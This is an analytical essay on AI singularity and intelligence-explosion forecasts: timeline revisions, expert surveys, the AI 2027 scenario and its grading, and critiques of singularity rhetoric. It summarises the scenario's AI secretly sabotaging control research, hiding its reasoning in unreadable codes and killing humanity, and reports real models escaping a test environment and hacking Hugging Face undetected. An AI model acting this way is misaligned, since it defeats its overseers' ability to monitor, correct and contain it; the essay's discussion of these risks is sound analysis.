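The AI Futures Project, which became known for its AI 2027 scenario, has often revised its forecasts. After publishing the scenario, it moved its dates later. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the project's December 2025 model predicted largely automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his own median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project moved its dates slightly closer again, and in November the whole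 team settled on 2027 for the harder milestone of an automated researcher.

A good forecaster may move a date first one way and then the other, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision would already have made it. But a date that moves by years within months is a weak basis for any plan that depends on its being right, and past revisions suggest that the next one could also be large.

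The November dates come from several methods. A straight-line extension of the recent rise in AI's research taste (its ability to choose promising experiments) gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. These dates agree quite well, but all three methods depend on data from one company, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than anything else. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the methods will be wrong together.

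Lifland and colleagues also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those had a superhuman researcher by February 2027. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound, but at most 4% of the futures in its most aggressive version met the condition. When a model gives such a low probability to what actually happens, it may be wrong about how AI progress works, and its forecast of what happens next may be wrong too. They looked for the reason their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion, though they found that the February 2027 date moves later if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

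Forecasters who extrapolate trends have long had trouble choosing which trend to extend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that their original model relied on METR's time horizon, although nobody knows what horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate the speed that programmers gain from using AI. If AI makes programmers three times as fast, the gain is 2, and the next doubling raises it to 4, making them five times as fast as they would be without AI. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it is much harder to measure than success on a set of test tasks.

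### What do researchers think of the explosion itself?

None of the dates in the table is for the singularity. Learning what researchers think of an intelligence explosion requires asking them directly.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts presented researchers with the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A little over half of respondents gave the argument at least roughly even odds of being broadly correct. Agreeing with it is quite different from predicting an intelligence explosion, because the argument concerns only what could happen if AI already did nearly all research and development.

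The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which of several scenarios would best match the state of AI in 2030. Its report first presented the result for the "rapid" scenario as a 23% probability. A critic pointed out that the panelists had given no probabilities. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The distinction matters because a panelist certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the others to choose "rapid".

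The institute's 2026 survey comes closer to giving a probability of the singularity. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society and puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humankind, so level 10 is a reasonable proxy for what he meant. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups gave level 9 more than twice the probability they gave level 10. Among panelists who had also answered nine months earlier, superforecasters raised their average forecast by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20.

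Cybernews asked the researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. 26.2% said that it already exists, and 21.4% expected it within two years. With 103 respondents, the first figure could easily be off by eight or nine points. It may also depend on what respondents count as recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this disagreement. Some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others see a better tool, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper. About 6% of respondents said that superintelligence already exists, which suggests that some of them use these terms very loosely.

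### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, a group of 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent paper yet on the subject. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This is much closer to the weak singularity hypothesis than to the strong one.

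They give no probability in the main text. They write that an explosion is possible, that a "coherent pathway" to it fits the existing evidence, and that AI's contribution hasn't yet reached the necessary threshold but is probably getting close. They are more definite about automation. Some extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years.

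They also admit that the evidence is thin. They rely on limited data and simplified models to assess diminishing returns, and they call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion. They have only indirect evidence on tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence on the time long training runs take.

According to the paper, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI fully automated the research, the return to research stayed at its estimated level of 1.2 to 1.9, and nothing else got in the way. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

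This result is sensitive to the return. In Jones's growth model, if software efficiency doubles every six months at first and copies of AI add up perfectly, progress becomes ten times as fast in 1.4 years with a return of 1.9, but takes almost four years to do so with a return of 1.2. The headline of 董's article in the Chinese financial press, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, says that a year of AI progress may in future take only five weeks, but omits all three conditions.

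The paper is good evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion has become respectable. The same article quotes Hinton as saying that many leading researchers only recently began to think an explosion might come soon. The paper is weaker evidence that those researchers are right, because Chan and colleagues mostly review existing estimates, and two of them, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, produced some of the work under review. Several others work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know more about it than outsiders do but also have an interest in its importance. But the paper's main purpose is to persuade governments to prepare, and a modest probability is enough for that.

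### Can anyone predict the growth of knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that predictions like these were impossible in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge is unpredictable because anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover next year would already have made the discovery. Popper applied this to any predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, and concluded that none can predict its own future results.

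This is a serious problem for anyone who describes life after the singularity in detail, but much less of one for anyone forecasting when AI will reach some level. For decades, engineers correctly predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, without knowing what future discoveries would make that possible. A forecaster can likewise give a probability that AI will automate AI research by 2030 and have no idea what the automated researchers will find.

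Popper accepted that social scientists can test theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The claim that an explosion will follow if the return to research stays above 1 is a prediction of this kind.

His argument still has some force when an event depends on a discovery that nobody has made. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. Extending a trend is a sensible way to estimate a date if current methods are enough. Otherwise, the forecaster has to guess how many breakthroughs are missing. Suppose the necessary breakthroughs come at random, once a decade on average. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is then 63%, but the chance of at least three is only 8%, and a forecaster can't work out from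 trends in today's benchmark scores how many are needed.

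## What does a scenario such as AI 2027 claim, and how should it be judged?

People write scenarios to work through what a government would have to deal with once AI research was automated, such as whether a rival country would have stolen the AI and how many weeks officials would have to react. Officials couldn't learn this from a median date for automated AI research. AI 2027, the best-known scenario about AI, has a year in its title, so readers easily mistake it for a dated forecast.

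### Why planners want several stories

Planners use a scenario to test a policy before they need it, by supposing the story is true and asking how well the policy would work. They need several stories because a policy can do well in one future and badly in another. A huge public data centre might be very valuable if AI takes off and an expensive mistake if progress stalls. A rule that makes AI companies report how much AI speeds up their research would cost little if progress stalls and could give months of warning if it doesn't. Someone who had read only the takeoff story might think the two were equally good ideas.

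*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, contains five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. CFG wants to show how policymakers' problems would vary with assumptions about progress and the concentration of power, rather than to predict one outcome.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead wrote *AI 2027* with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and rewrote the story until they found it plausible. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings, but both share the same events up to October 2027, by which time an intelligence explosion is well under way, so neither helps a planner who wants to know what to do if AI progress stalls.

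### The story and its speed-ups

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI models to help develop the next. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would without AI.

| Date in the story | Stage | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top human research engineers | 3 times |
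| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 times |
| August 2027 | The White House realises what is happening | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, in the racing ending | Not given |

These figures cover only algorithmic progress, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think accounts for about half of AI progress. Compute keeps growing at its normal rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress makes overall progress about five times as fast.

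AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. They only quadruple the pace of research, because research also depends on things other than coding.

If each speed-up in the table lasts until the next one, and the last continues until the end of December, the year 2027 contains about 22 years of algorithmic progress at the human pace, almost 17 of them in the last four months. The scenario is therefore possible only if about two decades' worth of algorithmic improvements remain. *AI 2027* explains that a speed-up doesn't create more room for improvement. If human researchers would hit a limit in five to ten years, AI that makes progress 100 times as fast would hit it in 18 to 36 days. A critic could accept every speed-up through the spring of 2027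 and still think the improvements would run out before superintelligence.

In the scenario, rivalry with China makes the situation more dangerous. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and by the autumn its leading company is only two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging research into controlling AI. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

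In the ending that the authors thought more likely, the company keeps racing. AI systems effectively run everything by 2030 and then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the team also tried to write a good ending in which two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Writing a scenario is useful here because it shows planners how much the hopeful ending depends on an easy technical solution.

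### What the year in the title meant

When the team started writing, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median year for AI that could automate all human work. His median had moved later by the time they published, but the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027, was 2030.

These views are consistent because the most likely year, or mode, can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of reaching some level in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over later years and the possibility that it never does. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that AI won't reach that level by the end of 2027.

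Several newspapers later compared the team's old mode with its new medians and so exaggerated how far it had moved its dates. The title AI 2027 encouraged this mistake. The team corrected the newspapers in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted that it hadn't given its old medians or its new mode much prominence. It added an explanation to the top of the scenario only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

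### How closely has reality followed the story?

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the story, the leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after, so by simple division reality moved at about a third of the story's pace.

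Other predictions did better or worse:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the story has AI rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- METR's time horizon for coding tasks grew almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the team's model that matched the story's dates.

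The team put the overall pace at about 65%, but that number depends on how it combined the predictions. Averaging within categories such as compute and revenue, then combining the categories, gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, which it considers less central to AI progress. That choice is reasonable, but it means the 65% partly reflects the team's judgement about which predictions matter most.

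At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would become 32, so the events it places in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The team thought the real dates would be even later, because it expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. The new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it leaves out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been poor. They also found that some predictions were clearly wrong. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this, and the public was much less worried about AI than they had expected.

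Naam disputes that the story is on track. The story implies that AI in July 2026 could complete tasks of about 11 hours with 80% reliability, 44 times as long as the 15-minute research tasks that OpenAI's models completed that reliably. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The difference matters a lot because, by his own conversion from benchmark scores, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would manage about 11 hours on METR's tasks. If that is right, AI was only about two months behind the story on the measure the story used, though it was still much worse at real research than that measure suggests.

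The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up research was one of its lowest-scoring, partly because the team's starting estimate was too high. After publication, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimates of the speed-up so much that its figure for late 2025 was about the same as its original figure for the start of that year.

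Later evidence from Anthropic changes this conclusion. In AI 2027, AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Cotra estimates, based on METR's assessment in November, that AI has already made Anthropic's algorithms improve two to three times as fast. If she is right, Anthropic is at or ahead of the scenario's pace on the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, though much of the evidence is still secret.

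Even if all of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and 2026 came true, that wouldn't confirm its later ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended existing trends for those two years, and they say their uncertainty increases substantially afterwards. Revenue and coding scores also can't show whether the AI system Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

### What was wrong with the timeline model?

The forecast of a superhuman coder relied on METR's time horizon, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. The team expected the doublings to keep getting faster, so that by March 2027 AI could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person years.

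The scenario depends on this acceleration. If the horizon doubled steadily every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years. At that rate, AI would have needed a horizon of 31 hours in March 2025 to reach even one working year, about 2,000 hours, by March 2027. In April 2026, more than a year after that starting date, the record at 80% reliability was still 1.5 hours.

A model with accelerating doublings is also hard to test. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35, so if automated coding needs a horizon a thousand times as long, it arrives only nine months later. If every doubling took four months, it would arrive 40 months later. The date therefore depends heavily on the assumption that growth accelerates, and is surprisingly insensitive to how hard it is to automate coding.

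After publication, the blogger titotal examined the model in detail and pointed out that a graph the team had shared widely didn't show a typical result. The team agreed, apologised and dropped one of its arguments for accelerating growth. The mistake also affected the later grading, in which the AI Futures Project found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the model's typical curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original graph.

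The team has changed the model several times since. Updates in July 2025 made the median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added the time needed to retrain AI after each improvement, because leaving it out had made very fast takeoffs look too likely. Lifland had distrusted the original model from the start. Its median was December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

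These problems weaken the case for the date more than the rest of the story. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished its timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late, when moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. The forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. Critics of the model therefore haven't refuted the plot, but readers shouldn't assume that a model produced it.

### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

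If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance (0.9^10). With twenty such steps, the chance falls to 12%. *AI 2027* contains many more than twenty steps, and some are much less likely than 90%. Lifland recalls giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story. The chance that everything happens as written is close to zero, and the team knows this.

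A scenario that chooses the most likely event at every step can still mislead. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. The safest guess for any one month is that nothing so strange will happen. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 63%, so a story without any would be too calm. He thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, although critics could easily have attacked each one.

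The ending could be much more likely than the full story, because many other stories could end the same way. If only three of the ten steps are necessary for the ending, their combined chance is 73%, compared with 35% for all ten. For example, OpenBrain could automate its research without China stealing anything. The ending depends more on other details. In the story, AI systems stop reasoning in written English and start using internal codes that people can't read. The team says that if this doesn't happen, people will notice dangerous goals much more easily, and the future will look more hopeful.

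Critics of a scenario should ask which steps its ending depends on and dispute those. Advocates have to show that the dangerous paths, taken together, are likely. It isn't enough to say that many paths lead to disaster, because many may also lead away from it.

A scenario can be useful even if its ending is unlikely. A company that read AI 2027 in 2025 might have noticed that spies could steal its models and improved its security. That would have been a good decision even if the theft described in the scenario never happened.

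### A plan is not a prediction

The same team, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and each can verify that the other complies. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

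The economics writer James Pethokoukis can imagine superintelligence arriving soon, but he can't take seriously growth of 50% in 2032 and an average of 100% through 2037, with employment falling to 12% (*FP! Week In Review #41*, Faster, Please!). He thinks the public would revolt long before then, and points out that Rhode Island has already regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. He suggests that a scenario with one absurd premise may be absurd as a whole, much as a legal maxim holds that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything.

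The growth figures are extreme. Five doublings make an economy 32 times as large, which would take about 175 years at 2% a year. But the maxim goes too far, because the parts of a scenario can be supported separately. The main reason for the deal is that an uncontrolled explosion would be dangerous, and that would be just as good a reason if the economy grew by 5% a year. Slower growth might even make the plan easier to carry out, since fewer people would lose their jobs at once.

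Pethokoukis's point about public anger is more serious. Governments have to be able to carry out a plan, and one that puts most of the population out of work within a decade needs a convincing account of why voters would allow it. That a plan probably won't happen is not in itself an objection, since its authors are trying to make it happen.

### When "if" quietly becomes "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects more generally that people who speculate in this way begin with "if this technology arrives", go on to "then we will face this problem", and soon treat the problem as if it already existed. He calls this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who quote him in their review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, worry that such stories draw attention away from the harm that AI and the companies behind it already do.

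The criticism fits some of the ways people read *AI 2027*. Its forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2027 assumes that AI becomes a superhuman coder in March of that year, and the later conflict with Agent-4 also assumes that Agent-4 has a particular set of goals. The team says so in its notes, but these conditions are easy to forget while reading a present-tense story about a whistleblower and a panicking White House. Lifland says the team chose to write a scenario partly because it feels more real than an abstract argument. That helps it get attention, but also makes it easy to overestimate how likely it is.

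People can avoid the mistake Nordmann describes by treating each step as conditional and multiplying the probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 25% chance of becoming a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, that superintelligence then has a 50% chance of following within a year, and that it has a 50% chance of having dangerous goals that nobody catches in time. The chance of all three is about 6%. A government would be wrong to treat disaster as settled, but a 6% chance of losing control of the world's most powerful technology still justifies a great deal of preparation.

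Bareis and colleagues also argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. They are too pessimistic about AI 2027, which makes many claims about 2025 and 2026 that people can check. But they are right about much of what makes the scenario frightening, which happens later and depends on AI that doesn't exist yet.

A planner who reads CFG's five scenarios side by side is less likely to forget that each is conditional, because they include both an AI winter and an intelligence explosion, which can't both be treated as settled.

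## In what sense is the singularity a metaphor or a faith?

CFG's scenarios are all conditional. When Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he stated no condition and didn't say what would show that he was wrong. Some critics think such talk is only a figure of speech, and others think it belongs to a new religion.

### What carries over from mathematics and physics

Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function behaves much more wildly than one that simply goes to infinity. For example, 2^(1/x) has an essential singularity at x = 0. It is 1,024 when x is 0.1 but only about 0.001 when x is −0.1. If x can be a complex number, the function comes as close as you like to any value, however near x stays to zero. Ulam doesn't say whether he meant the technical sense, but it would suit his remark quite well, because a future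 that could turn out almost any way is hard to plan for even if nothing in it is infinite.

In physics, a singularity is a place where a theory's equations no longer give meaningful results. The newsletter Telling the Future compares the centre of a black hole to dividing by zero, because the equations for the curvature of spacetime stop making sense there.

Some singularities exist only in the description. Longitude is undefined at the North Pole, but the ice there is like the ice a mile away. Kurzweil's best-known chart may have a fault of this kind. It plots milestones in evolution and technology, and the gaps between them shrink as they approach the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that he has mistaken the way people remember history for a trend in history itself. If someone lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, each gap is a tenth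 of the one before, so events seem to accelerate towards the present. A chronicler in 1500 could have made a similar list and concluded that the singularity was imminent.

Kurzweil's list also leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fit the pattern. He found the same trend in milestones from fifteen other sources, but their agreement adds little if the people who chose them share his viewpoint. This objection doesn't apply to his figures for computer chips, which engineers measured at the time.

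The failure of old models is the part of the black hole comparison that best applies to history. An economic model that assumes a worker takes twenty years to raise and educate would be useless if a company could copy one in minutes. Vinge seems to have meant something like this, and perhaps never intended a strict analogy.

Technological progress can't become literally infinite, as a mathematical singularity can, because chips and energy are finite. There is probably no single point at which all prediction fails, either. Forecasts of wages might fail early, forecasts of election results a little later, and tables of eclipses never. Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and when people pressed him about what lay behind it, he liked to answer, "Why do you think I called it the Singularity?" The joke treats everything about the future as equally unknowable.

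### Could people cross the horizon without noticing?

Nothing, including light, can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, so outsiders can't see in. Vinge's school borrows this feature. A traveller who crosses the horizon also can't come back, and Bostrom drew on this second feature in a 2026 interview with Business Insider. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he compared the singularity to gliding over the horizon. The traveller is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

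He is right about the physics if the black hole is large enough. Near a small one, gravity would tear the traveller apart before the horizon, but the traveller could cross the horizon of a very large one unharmed. No instrument on board could find the exact boundary, because its position depends partly on what falls in later. Similarly, whether society passed a point of no return in 2026 may depend on what governments do in 2028.

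This makes it reasonable to say that people *might* have crossed the line, but very hard to justify saying that they have. Altman nonetheless wrote on his blog in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, this means that nobody can stop what is coming. But in September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman supported him, which makes sense only if slowing down is still possible.

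The same blog post has a second picture that doesn't fit the first. According to TechRadar, Altman wrote that "from a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit" and that people are climbing a long exponential curve. An exponential curve has no horizon, because no point on it is special. If something doubles every year, it is always twice what it was a year earlier and half what it will be a year later.

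### Has it begun?

Altman's announcement of the singularity in 2026 followed a similar one by Musk in January, as IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* notes. On 19 May Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, closed more than two hours of product announcements by saying, "we're at the foothills of the singularity". Altman's podcast came out on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Musk then wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity."

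Journalists who covered Altman's remark had to explain the word to their readers, and their explanations differ:

- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes it as AI that surpasses humans.
- ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes a threshold at which AI can improve itself and sets off rapid progress.
- The Week describes the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's self-improvement.
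- IBTimes UK requires AI both to surpass human intelligence and to improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

An AI system could meet the second description without meeting the first.

Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that, as far as he knows, none of the company heads has defined the term. Hassabis had, however, offered an interpretation, telling Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that it "means the era that we're in". But that hardly answers the complaint, because it could be said at any time.

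Marcus then tries several definitions and concludes that "no matter how you slice it" the singularity hasn't arrived. The table adds a few definitions he leaves out.

| What "singularity" might mean | The situation in late 2026 | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| The era we are in | Nothing could count against it | Yes, by definition |
| AI speeds up AI research | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, and guesses that AI caused most of the change | Probably |
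| AI progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips | Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the feedback below the threshold | Probably not |
| AI is beyond human control | OpenAI could still shut down the models that hacked Hugging Face | Not in general, but disputed |
| Nobody can see what comes next | Forecasters still give dates, though these differ by decades | Depends on the subject |
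| People merge with machines and become much smarter | Marcus finds that this clearly hasn't happened | No |
| A machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | Marcus counts at most two successes on a list of ten expert-level tasks | No |

Marcus is right that the singularity hasn't come under the demanding definitions, including Good's and Kurzweil's. He goes too far with "no matter how you slice it", because AI already speeds up AI research at some companies. He also cites the rehiring of workers, but that is weaker evidence because the economy may lag behind AI.

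Marcus says that people can still switch AI off and that the Hugging Face hack was a drill that someone at OpenAI launched without the usual safeguards. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, adds that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and hadn't set their own goals or become able to sustain themselves. Both points count against the idea of an independent machine mind. But according to Telling the Future, hundreds of agents escaped undetected, and an off switch is of little use if nobody knows that agents have escaped.

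Nobody can score Altman's sentence as a forecast without first choosing a definition of the singularity. If the sentence is treated as a forecast made with complete confidence, it would get the best possible Brier score under the definition "AI that speeds up AI research" and the worst possible score if the word means Good's machine.

The essayist Freddie deBoer argues more broadly in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* that the singularity has no clear criteria, so nobody can falsify it. This is a fair criticism of Altman's and Musk's announcements, but it doesn't apply to everyone who uses the idea, because anyone can choose a row of the table and say how to measure it.

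Altman's gradual version of the singularity is harder to test than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break, so it would count against him if 2045 passed without one. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the change comes bit by bit while daily life still seems normal, people could treat every new capability as another sign of it. Altman could fix this by naming a result that would change his mind, such as AI progress in 2028 that was no faster than in 2024.

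Hassabis explained his use of the word to Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), saying that he chose terms that were "a little bit provocative" because governments and economists weren't taking AI seriously enough. He also said in the interview that AI had so far shown only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive. In June, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people would recognise the foothills ten years later. His metaphor is more modest than Altman's, and he doesn't claim that anyone has reached the singularity itself.

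### Is it a religion?

The resemblance to religion is clearest in Kurzweil's predictions. His father died in 1970, and Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his letters, music and bills. He expects AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and other people's memories to create a program he can talk to as if it were his father. By 2029, he says, people who look after themselves will gain a year of life expectancy for every year they live. In case he dies before then, he plans to leave instructions for future machines to bring him back too. In his account, the singularity also ends poverty and disease, and people merged with machines go on to change the structure of the universe.

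The religion scholar Robert Geraci, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), compares books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, a flawed world gives way to a perfect one, where people live on in new and better bodies. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He also quoted the phrase "the rapture for nerds", a joke he credited to the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod. Some Christians believe that in the rapture, Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

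Vinge had noticed the resemblance long before. In the afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 was mixing with what he considered objective evidence of a singularity.

Other advocates fit the religious reading less well. Vinge thought the singularity might lead to human extinction, and Good's argument includes no promise of eternal life. Religious stories about the end of the world also contain destruction, so one could argue that the reading still applies. But if it fits hope and terror equally well, it's hard to say what would count against it, which is the same weakness deBoer finds in the singularity.

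In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for "Singularitarians", who believe that the singularity is a secular event that would benefit the world, and who work to bring it about. The principles sound a lot like a creed. Within eight months, though, he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making AI safe. Religious believers change their minds too, but Yudkowsky changed his over how machines might behave, a question that other people can examine.

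Advocates can also accept all these comparisons and point out that a belief's origin doesn't show whether it's false. *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is very critical of Kurzweil, has a good example. Early in 2020 its author saw an anonymous online post predicting that coronavirus cases in the United States would reach the hundreds of thousands by the end of March. The claim seemed too outlandish to be true, but the author looked for a mistake in the reasoning and couldn't find an obvious one. Within weeks the prediction had proved correct.

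Motives matter when people have to rely on someone's judgement. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which doesn't seem to have happened. Someone who badly wants to live forever may well be too hopeful about medicine, so Kurzweil's medical dates deserve extra checking. But his wish has no bearing on how many transistors fit on a chip, and when critics call his view religious, he points to his data on computing.

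### What talk of a singularity does

The singularity can attract money even if it is only a metaphor. Google and the software company Autodesk helped to fund Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, and Google hired him in 2012 at the personal invitation of its co-founder Larry Page. DeBoer thinks the idea's vagueness is useful to journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price, because it leaves room for grander claims.

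Some critics are more worried about what the idea of the singularity draws attention away from. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in a 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, that fear of superintelligence distracts people in rich countries from real problems. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, in *Le Mythe de la singularité* (2017), suspects that the story helps large technology companies hide their political ambitions.

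Bareis and colleagues looked for these effects in 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found that the papers often move from discussing today's AI to discussing "AGI" or "singularity" without defining either term, and that belief in AGI is closer to a mindset than to a theory. In some papers they saw an "almost messianic confidence" that machines will equal or surpass people. Hardly any of the papers discuss the chips, investment and politics that such machines would depend on. Bareis and colleagues borrow the term "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people face now.

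They also give examples of influence on policy. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament. A California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it.

These examples show that politicians listened, but not that they did less about discrimination or surveillance as a result. Showing that would require comparing laws or budgets before and after. The California bill also fits poorly with the view that such talk mainly serves technology companies, since it would have imposed new duties on them. The review covers only papers in two academic databases as of September 2024, so it misses most of the economic work on self-improvement. Much of that work is about the shortages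 of chips and money that Bareis and colleagues accuse the field of ignoring.

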